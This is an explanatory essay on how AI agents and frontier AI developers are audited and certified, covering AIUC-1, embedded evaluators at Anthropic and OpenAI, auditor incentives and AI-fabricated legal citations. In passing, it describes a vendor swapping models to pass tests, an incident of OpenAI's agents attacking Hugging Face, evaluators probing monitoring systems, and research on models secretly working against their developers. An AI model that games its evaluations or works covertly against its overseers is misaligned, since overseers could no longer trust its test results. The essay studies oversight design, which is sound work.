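Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says this covers the code in use, its configuration and its logs. AIUC then reads the audit material and issues the certificate. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, puts the whole process at four to eight weeks for most organisations. Kvist broadly confirmed a price of between five and six figures a year, depending on the product.

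The certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, the vendor must have the agent tested at least every three months and audited again each year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. Early that year it also merged a separate requirement on approving system changes into a broader one on accountability. Two certificates issued six months apart can therefore be based on different rules, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which version of the standard each agent met.

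### The day after the test

Suppose the agent passes its quarterly tests on 1 March, and on 2 March the vendor moves it to a new model. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to document which changes need formal approval and to test those changes before release, but the vendor writes that list and runs those tests itself. The next outside test could be three months away, and an agent that holds a million conversations a year would have about 250,000 of them before then. If the model's provider made the change without announcing it, the vendor might not know there was anything to test.

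AIUC's filing lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools and wider permissions. AIUC recommends rechecking only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest has not changed. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the bank to do work that it may have believed the certification had already covered.

A certificate can also mislead buyers about what it covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. A company with five agents could certify only the safest and advertise the result on its home page. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to see the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also warns that vendors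 can meet some requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens to a certificate when an agent fails a retest, and it advises vendors to ask their auditor. Buyers have reason to ask too, since a vendor might still be showing its certificate after its agent fails.

Even a current certificate for the right agent may not apply to the buyer's circumstances. An agent that handled the vendor's standard refund policy correctly may misread a bank's more complicated one. AIUC says in its filing that certification does not guarantee safety, and that a vendor's certificates do not show that a particular use is properly configured. Kvist says the company has been experimenting with certifying an agent inside one customer's systems. That would be stronger evidence, but the vendor would have to pay for it again with each customer.

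### One company, several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate qualifies an agent for. According to Zeltser, security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

Commercial incentives could make certification lenient. A lenient standard is easier to sell, and a tester who fails a vendor risks losing next year's fee. An accredited auditor needs AIUC's permission to do this work and needs the vendor to choose it for the job. More certificates also mean more potential insurance customers. For ISO 42001, by contrast, the organisation that accredits the auditors does not sell the certificates.

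AIUC also helps vendors pass. According to Schellman, AIUC's team finds the gaps in a vendor's defences, works with the vendor to close them and then runs the tests. Schellman says that it only assesses vendors and never advises them. The audit of the evidence is therefore separate from the advice, but the test attacks on the agent, which are the main reason to prefer AIUC-1 to the other schemes, are not. One practical argument for combining advice and testing is that a tester who has just found a weakness knows how to fix it. But a tester who helped design a defence may be slow to see what is wrong with it.

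Zeltser compares the arrangement with issuer-pays credit ratings. When Labenz raised this comparison with the founders, Kvist answered that Moody's had no financial stake beyond trust, while insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies backed by other insurers' money. Those insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so heavy losses would leave it with much less or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would also stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business.

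The reply depends on how much AIUC would lose. Its partner insurers pay the claims, so it can lose only income. According to Why You Should Join and Mindgard, that income is a commission on the premiums and perhaps a bonus if claims stay low. None of these accounts gives the percentages. Dattani described all of the income as tied to profit, but Why You Should Join says that such a firm typically earns most of its income from commission on premiums, which does not depend on claims.

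Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 vendors each pay AIUC $50,000 for a certificate and pay insurers $75,000 for a policy. AIUC receives 20 per cent of the premiums as commission, and another 5 per cent if claims are low. One year, the insurers pay $10 million in claims.

| | AIUC's income | Fall from a good year |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | $6.9 million | – |
| Bad year, only the bonus depends on claims | $6.5 million | $0.4 million |
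| Bad year, all insurance income depends on claims | $5 million | $1.9 million |
| Insurers leave, and half the vendors follow | $2.5 million | $4.4 million |

In the second row, AIUC loses less than 4 per cent of what its insurers lose. Its main stake is its future business, shown in the last row, and Moody's had the same kind of stake.

The founders are still right that their position differs from a rating agency's. The insurers receive every claim, have their own money at risk and can end the partnership. An investor who bought a badly rated bond had no such power over Moody's. But this discipline works only for losses that a policy covers, and a vendor can buy the certificate without a policy. If that vendor's agent fails, no claim reaches an insurer. Vendors also pay for AIUC's tests, whereas insurers at first paid for those of Underwriters Laboratories, the precedent that Kvist cites.

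In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and argues that banks should be free to use other frameworks. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC too, because if its tests miss a weakness, every agent that passed them may share it.

### Hundreds of reports with the same sentence

SOC 2 relies on independent accountants, professional rules and many years of practice. An affair involving the American start-up Delve, which became public in March 2026, raised the question of whether these are enough. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar approvals. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and promised to get customers approved in days instead of months.

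In December 2025 an unsigned email told hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public. The email also alleged that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. Several customers pooled what they knew, and one published the results in *Delve* under the pseudonym deepdelver (2026). These are allegations by an anonymous customer, not findings of a court or professional body.

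The group counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files. A sentence about security software on employees' devices and a garbled one about cloud systems each appeared in 493 of them. Of the reports, 259 were Type II, which requires an auditor to test whether controls worked over time. According to deepdelver, all 259 described the same tests and reached the same conclusions.

The shared sentences are weaker evidence than the shared conclusions, because the company under audit supplies the description of its systems and many companies start from a template. An auditor's conclusions should differ between companies, because they depend on what happened at each one. Yet all 259 reports stated that the auditor could not test one control because nobody in a key role had changed during the period. Even if only one company in 50 makes such a change in three months, the chance that none of 259 would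 do so is about one in 190. All 259 also stated that no customer had left and no security incident had occurred.

A more serious allegation is that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied its signature or a description of its business. An auditor cannot have tested a company it knew nothing about. A conscientious auditor could still have rewritten the drafts before signing, but the article alleges that the audit firms signed them unchanged, which would be plain rubber-stamping.

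Delve's software allegedly offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which they could accept with a click. It also allegedly produced a public web page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work.

Delve denied the allegations. Its chief executive told customers that the email contained "falsified claims" and that there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report". The company admitted that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but said that no outsider had entered its platform. It later claimed in an article, as quoted by deepdelver, that "no two audit reports are the same". If the leaked files are genuine and the final versions matched them, they contradict that claim.

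Buyers had little chance of noticing. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a buyer normally sees one supplier's report and has nothing to compare it with. According to deepdelver, quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for supporting documents, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Deepdelver's company had never had one and lost several deals as a result.

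The supplier had little reason to complain, because it wanted a report that would close sales and for a while it had one. The author admits that the supplier knew its policies were inaccurate, adopted them anyway and said nothing when Delve's software gave customers false answers.

The low price was a warning sign, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, which was also to cover a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. That leaves at most $30 an hour for the test. Why You Should Join puts the usual cost of a SOC 2 audit alone at $20,000 to $60,000.

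The author's company, a Delve customer, took down its security page, stopped relying on Delve and had to redo the work by hand. Delve closed access to the files and, according to the article, reportedly moved much of its work on another security standard to a different audit firm. If the allegations are true, the accountants' professional rules did not prevent the misconduct, which came to light because someone left a spreadsheet open.

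### The implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

A certifier can also follow its rules and still approve a fraud. Breast implants sold in Europe needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a government has authorised. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired one from the German group TÜV Rheinland. European law let PIP choose a procedure in which the certifier assessed the design documents and audited the company's quality system but did not have to test the implants. The quality-system audit was similar to an ISO 42001 audit, which examines a management system.

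PIP's documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008, and former employees told investigators that they hid the industrial gel before the visits. Surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing, and French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

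PIP was insolvent, so patients sued the certifier. TÜV Rheinland replied that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. She argued that an unannounced visit or a check of delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Her argument is plausible, because a company that buys too little approved gel cannot be putting it in every implant.

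In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. If there is evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, however, it must take all the steps needed to do its job. The court agreed that the law was meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in the German courts later that year because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to suspect a problem.

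Later rulings were harder on the certifier. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case brought by a health insurer, that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether this one had. French courts reached conflicting decisions for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The European Union now also requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

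AIUC-1 protects better against this kind of fraud than the old implant rules did, because AIUC tests the agent itself. But vendors know roughly when each quarterly test is due, and they can swap software more easily than PIP could swap gel. A dishonest vendor could run a reliable, expensive model during the test and a cheaper one afterward. Auditors might find the switch in the logs they review, as PIP's fraud might have been found in its invoices, provided that someone compares the logs with what customers received.

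Patients in Europe could at least cite a law written to protect them. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so someone harmed by a certified agent would have to rely on general law. They would have some help from an American precedent, *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), in which a customer who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A California appeals court let the customer sue for negligent misrepresentation because the publisher had endorsed the shoes to encourage people to buy them, even though it had neither made nor sold them.

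That reasoning protects people who relied on the endorsement. A bank that chose an agent because of its certificate might have a claim against the certifier, unless a contract or disclaimer ruled it out. The bank's customers would find it much harder to sue, since most would never have heard of the certificate.

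## Who should choose and pay the auditors of AI companies?

The implant maker PIP chose and paid its own certifier, as vendors of AI agents do. Companies usually hire their auditors the same way, so an honest auditor may have to displease the customer who pays it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers the best evidence of what happens when the customer can no longer choose its auditor.

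### Gujarat's polluting factories

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, takes samples and reports to the state regulator. An audit team may take on at most 15 plants, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files a false report can lose its certification. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Collecting and analysing the samples would have cost more, so some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

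*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the regulator at 473 plants. In a random half of the plants, the researchers changed four things at once. Each of these plants had to use an auditor drawn by lot. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Each audit had a one-in-five chance of an unannounced recheck, in which an independent agency took the same readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the rechecks.

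Among the plants that still hired their own auditors, 29 per cent of audits falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, with many of the false readings just below it. Such false reports were 80 per cent less common in the other group. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement came from the new terms rather than from better auditors.

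The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a mid-ranked plant cleaner than about 58 per cent of the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them as a package. They have some evidence that the accuracy pay helped by itself, but it does not come from the random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is fairly easy to recheck, since a second team can take another sample within weeks. A second auditor of an AI company could rerun a test on the same version of a model, but would find it harder to recheck a judgement about a disaster that has never happened.

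### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron's collapse shows that even an auditor with an enormous business to lose can fail. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Together these fees were little more than half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so on the honesty condition no single client was worth the risk. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. Almost nothing was left of Andersen by 2005, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

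The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting and created a private non-profit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. American companies still choose and pay their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

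### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The companies had previously let outsiders test models and look for gaps in their safeguards, usually with much less access to internal records.

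Anthropic moved first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, had begun working with this kind of access by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

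Anthropic compares the team to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The team has similar access but not the same authority, because bank examiners represent a government agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

METR's reports show how much the redactions matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen little beyond the company's own internal report. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen far more this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.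 Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Even if an audit were heavily redacted, METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers would learn the conclusions of a better-informed judge but could not check the reasoning. The audit would therefore be a credence good, meaning one whose quality its users cannot judge for themselves, and its value would depend on METR's independence.

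Some evidence suggests that METR does more than approve what its host writes. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks trying to break some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about particular parts of the text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that simply approved Anthropic's reports would not have raised that doubt in public. METR's independence would face a harder test if it found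 something that should delay a profitable model.

In September, before the new terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

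The strongest criticism is that the company can withdraw an evaluator's access. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, yet METR needs Anthropic's permission for access. Social ties are harder to assess. They could make an evaluator too lenient, but people who understand these models well enough to audit them tend to know one another, and a rule as strict as the one for accountants could exclude many of the best evaluators.

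OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and chose four organisations for it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

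Three of the arrangements, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, differ in terms that affect what the public will learn. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements already named.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
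| Team and time | Six people, since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| What the company can remove | Material in set categories, as judged by Anthropic | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
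| What the evaluator can still disclose | Whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the work |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and must approve each member of the team. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's full findings, including anything redacted from the public version. The committee can compare the two versions, which gives OpenAI's managers a reason not to redact too much.

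The rules about employees are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that employees help auditors "find your blind spots".

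Her objection is serious, because at PIP employees knew about the industrial gel while the official auditors found nothing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with starting the programme voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

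### How much an audit should prove

These pilots resemble parts of a plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify what the leading AI developers say about safety and security. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which would gain business or influence from such a system. The paper notes that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

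Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm before it is released or even if it never is. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. OpenAI bans Transluce from publishing results for internal models, so the published results omit models that this plan considers essential to examine.

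The plan would also grade the audits. At the lowest of four "AI Assurance Levels", an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, it sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and assesses the company as a whole. At the highest, it could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as best practice in early 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

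The levels would help readers judge how much to trust an approval, which a simple pass does not show. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first, since it covers internal research and draws on far more than the company's own account. The assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should see models' inner workings, training processes, computing use and the minutes of decisions, and should interview staff. The company could show some secrets only to a few auditors working on site under a confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a shorter version. Any finding would lapse automatically when an assumption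 behind it no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model.

To keep auditors independent, the plan calls for public disclosure of their financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board created after the Enron scandal, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The plan also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

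### Private verifiers with a state licence

Several American legislators would go further and give private auditors a legal role. Under their bills, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and license independent verification organisations (IVOs). These private bodies would work out the detailed tests and compete to check developers against the outcomes. The government could revoke the licence of any that did the job badly.

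The scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball supports a version of it that he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom, a non-profit, has turned that version into model legislation. They argue that lawmakers understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that any detailed rule lawmakers wrote would soon be out of date. A private verifier can hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a new law.

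AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the idea's legal status.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House of Representatives | Would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026 |
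| SB 813, California | Would have given developers a shield from injury lawsuits if they met the standards of a body accredited by the state attorney general | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years; a certificate helps a company in court but does not fully protect it | Enacted in spring 2026 |
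| Virginia | Directs a state commission to study the model | Study only |

The measures give developers different reasons to care about the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad report could reach an official, while California's measure would have protected a developer with a good report from claims for damages. Such a certificate would be very valuable even if it were wrong, just as an AAA grade reduced the capital a bank had to hold whether or not the grade was accurate. Connecticut's version is less dangerous because an injured person can still sue and persuade a court that the certificate was undeserved.

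### Referees and insurers

The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO under these frameworks, so an IVO that insisted on a costly safeguard could lose the customer to one that did not. The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that assessed a developer's risks too leniently would have to pay the claims from its own capital.

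Supporters of IVOs can answer that the risk of losing a licence also discourages leniency. With at most five licences in Connecticut, each should be valuable, and Strausz's theory suggests that a certifier with a large share of the market is harder to bribe. But this risk deters leniency only if the state finds out about lenient approvals, and the state turned to IVOs because it lacked the expertise to judge developers itself. Officials might learn of a bad approval only after a disaster. The FRONTIER Act's reports to federal overseers would help somewhat if the overseers had staff who could read them critically.

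A legislature could also keep licensing IVOs and stop developers from choosing their own. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would end the competition for customers that is supposed to improve the tests. The state could restore some competition by giving more work to IVOs whose past judgements had proved accurate.

Under compulsory insurance, the developer would still choose its insurer, and could prefer one that asked few questions. This is less worrying than shopping for an auditor, because a careless insurer would have to pay for some of the damage, but only up to the policy limit. Suppose a disaster would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and a $4 million audit would lead to repairs that halved the chance. The audit would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, but an insurer that had sold a $500 million policy would save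 only $2.5 million, so it would skip the audit. With a $2 billion policy, it would save $10 million and want the audit done. Insurers have told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars, which is too little on these invented figures.

Combining compulsory insurance with California's shield would also defeat the purpose of the insurance, because the shield would spare insurers the losses meant to make them careful. Insurers seldom publish what their inspectors find, so the public would see at most that a developer had a policy, whereas readers of METR's reports can see where METR disagrees with Anthropic, even with large parts missing.

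The most common objection to insurance is that nobody has the data to price an AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest a remedy borrowed from American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government agreed to share the largest losses from terrorism with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud company. Most insurers must take part, and more than 90 per cent usually respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

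A similar exercise for AI would give insurers a common set of estimates and make them think about losses that have no precedent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters may be larger and less predictable than terrorist attacks, and may set off further disasters. Insurers are good at estimating what a blackout or a poisoned water supply would cost, but to set a premium they also need to know how likely an AI system is to cause one, and whether a particular developer's safeguards make it less likely. The exercise would not tell them this, so they would still need auditors, although the insurance proposal would change who hires them.

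### Four ways to pay an auditor

An example with invented figures shows why the Gujarat trial may have needed all its parts. Suppose a proper audit of an AI developer costs $3 million and the fee is $4 million a year. If the auditor values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, its future profits from this client are worth $9 million. When the developer chooses the auditor, a harsh report loses the client half the time, at an expected cost of $4.5 million. A falsely reassuring report is discovered only one time in ten, at an expected cost of $0.9 million, so the auditor expects to earn more by giving false reassurance.

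If a regulator assigns auditors instead, they lose nothing by writing a harsh report, so they no longer have that reason to be lenient. But an auditor can still save $3 million by skipping the work, against an expected loss of only $0.9 million. If a second auditor rechecks one audit in five and always notices a skipped one, the chance of discovery rises to 28 per cent and the expected loss to about $2.5 million, which is still less than the saving. If the fee also rises to $4.5 million, the expected loss reaches $3.8 million and skipping the audit no longer pays. In this example, assignment, rechecks and a higher fee are all necessary.

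The four main designs differ in who does the choosing as well as in where the money comes from.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | Simple, and the developer may share more with an auditor it trusts | A harsh auditor can lose the client |
| Random assignment | A regulator, by lot | A developer cannot reward leniency with more work | Few auditors have the right skills |
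| Common fund | Whoever manages the fund | The auditor's income does not depend on one developer | The developers may influence the fund |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The payer loses money if the audit is wrong | Interest ends at the policy limit, and findings may stay private |

Random assignment and a common fund are separate reforms, although Gujarat combined them. A developer could pay a fixed fee to an auditor drawn by lot, or pick its own auditor and have a fund pay the bill. Taking away the developer's choice of auditor probably matters more than changing who pays. An auditor paid by a fund still has a reason to please the developer if the developer decides whether to rehire it next year.

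Assigning auditors at random is harder with AI developers than with factories. Any certified team could measure smoke or waste water at 473 plants, but there are only a few leading AI developers and a few organisations able to audit them. These organisations also specialise. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their makers, and SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, works on biological risks. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess, EconoTimes reported. A regulator could choose at random within each specialty, but with two or three candidates the developer could often guess which auditor it would get.

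The design may suit the vendors of ordinary AI agents better. There are many more of them, their audits are more alike, and a second auditor could rerun the same attacks on the same version of a refund agent within two weeks. Without any new law, AIUC could assign its accredited audit firms to vendors by lottery and recheck a fifth of the firms' work, though vendors who disliked this could go elsewhere.

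A common fund seems more practical for the leading developers. Donations could supply some of the money (METR invites them on its website), but donors can lose interest, and the public has no say in what they fund. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. A levy would keep auditors independent only if neither the developers nor an official eager to please them could cut the budget after an unwelcome report.

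Insurers could supplement such a system. They could use the auditors' findings to set premiums, and the claims they receive would show over time which audits had missed something. This would serve as a recheck like the one used in Gujarat, but for rare disasters it would come far too late to discipline the auditor who made the mistake.

Each of these designs also requires that the auditor have access to the company. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. METR and the assessors at OpenAI work by agreement with the companies they assess, and their best protection at present is the right to say publicly what they could not see.

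## Can checking keep up with the number and speed of AI agents?

Gujarat's auditors visited each factory three times a year. An AI agent can finish thousands of jobs between two such visits, so most of the checking falls to whoever signs off the work each day. Lawyers are a good test of how well that works, because a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, can be fined or even lose their licence if the contents are false, and faces opponents who want to find mistakes.

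### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings in which AI invented material, usually cases that do not exist. It held 2,334 decisions in November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

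The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the fall largely to better AI models. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database months late. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) counted 712 cases by the end of December 2025, but the latest figures imply about 940 from before 2026. No decline is visible in Britain yet. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed and suspected cases on 28 October, up from 76 in Lee's list of 3 September.

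Most penalties are modest. A May 2026 version of Charlotin's database includes 18 recent American cases against lawyers. Nine carried a money penalty, with a median of $2,500 and a maximum of $17,200. Courts mostly gave warnings to people who represented themselves. One court went much further, ordering a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommending that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

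The penalty also seems to depend on what the lawyer does after the error is discovered. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 resolved cases against American lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the error were much less likely to face serious consequences.

### Why better models can mean less checking

Researchers at Princeton University gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same 100 or so legal drafting requests and looked up more than 8,000 citations in the answers. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, a worse rate than some earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases in each document and chose less familiar ones, which take longer to check. The experiment did not include models newer than GPT-5.1, so it is compatible with Charlotin's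 view that the latest models have improved.

As models improve, however, people have less reason to check their work. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $300, to look up 20 citations. Penalties in the 18 cases above averaged about $2,300, counting the lawyers who paid nothing. If a model invents 6.57 per cent of its citations, and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one fake. A lawyer who was sure to be caught would expect to lose about $1,700 by skipping the check. If a better model invents only one citation in 200, the chance falls to about 10 per cent and the expected penalty to about $220, which is less than the cost of checking. The lawyer would still be risking their reputation and the client's case, but the fine alone would no longer justify the work.

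Software can remove most of that hour. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it cannot find. The tool cannot check whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, which takes careful reading. Hicks also describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points on the client's behalf, a mistake that only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

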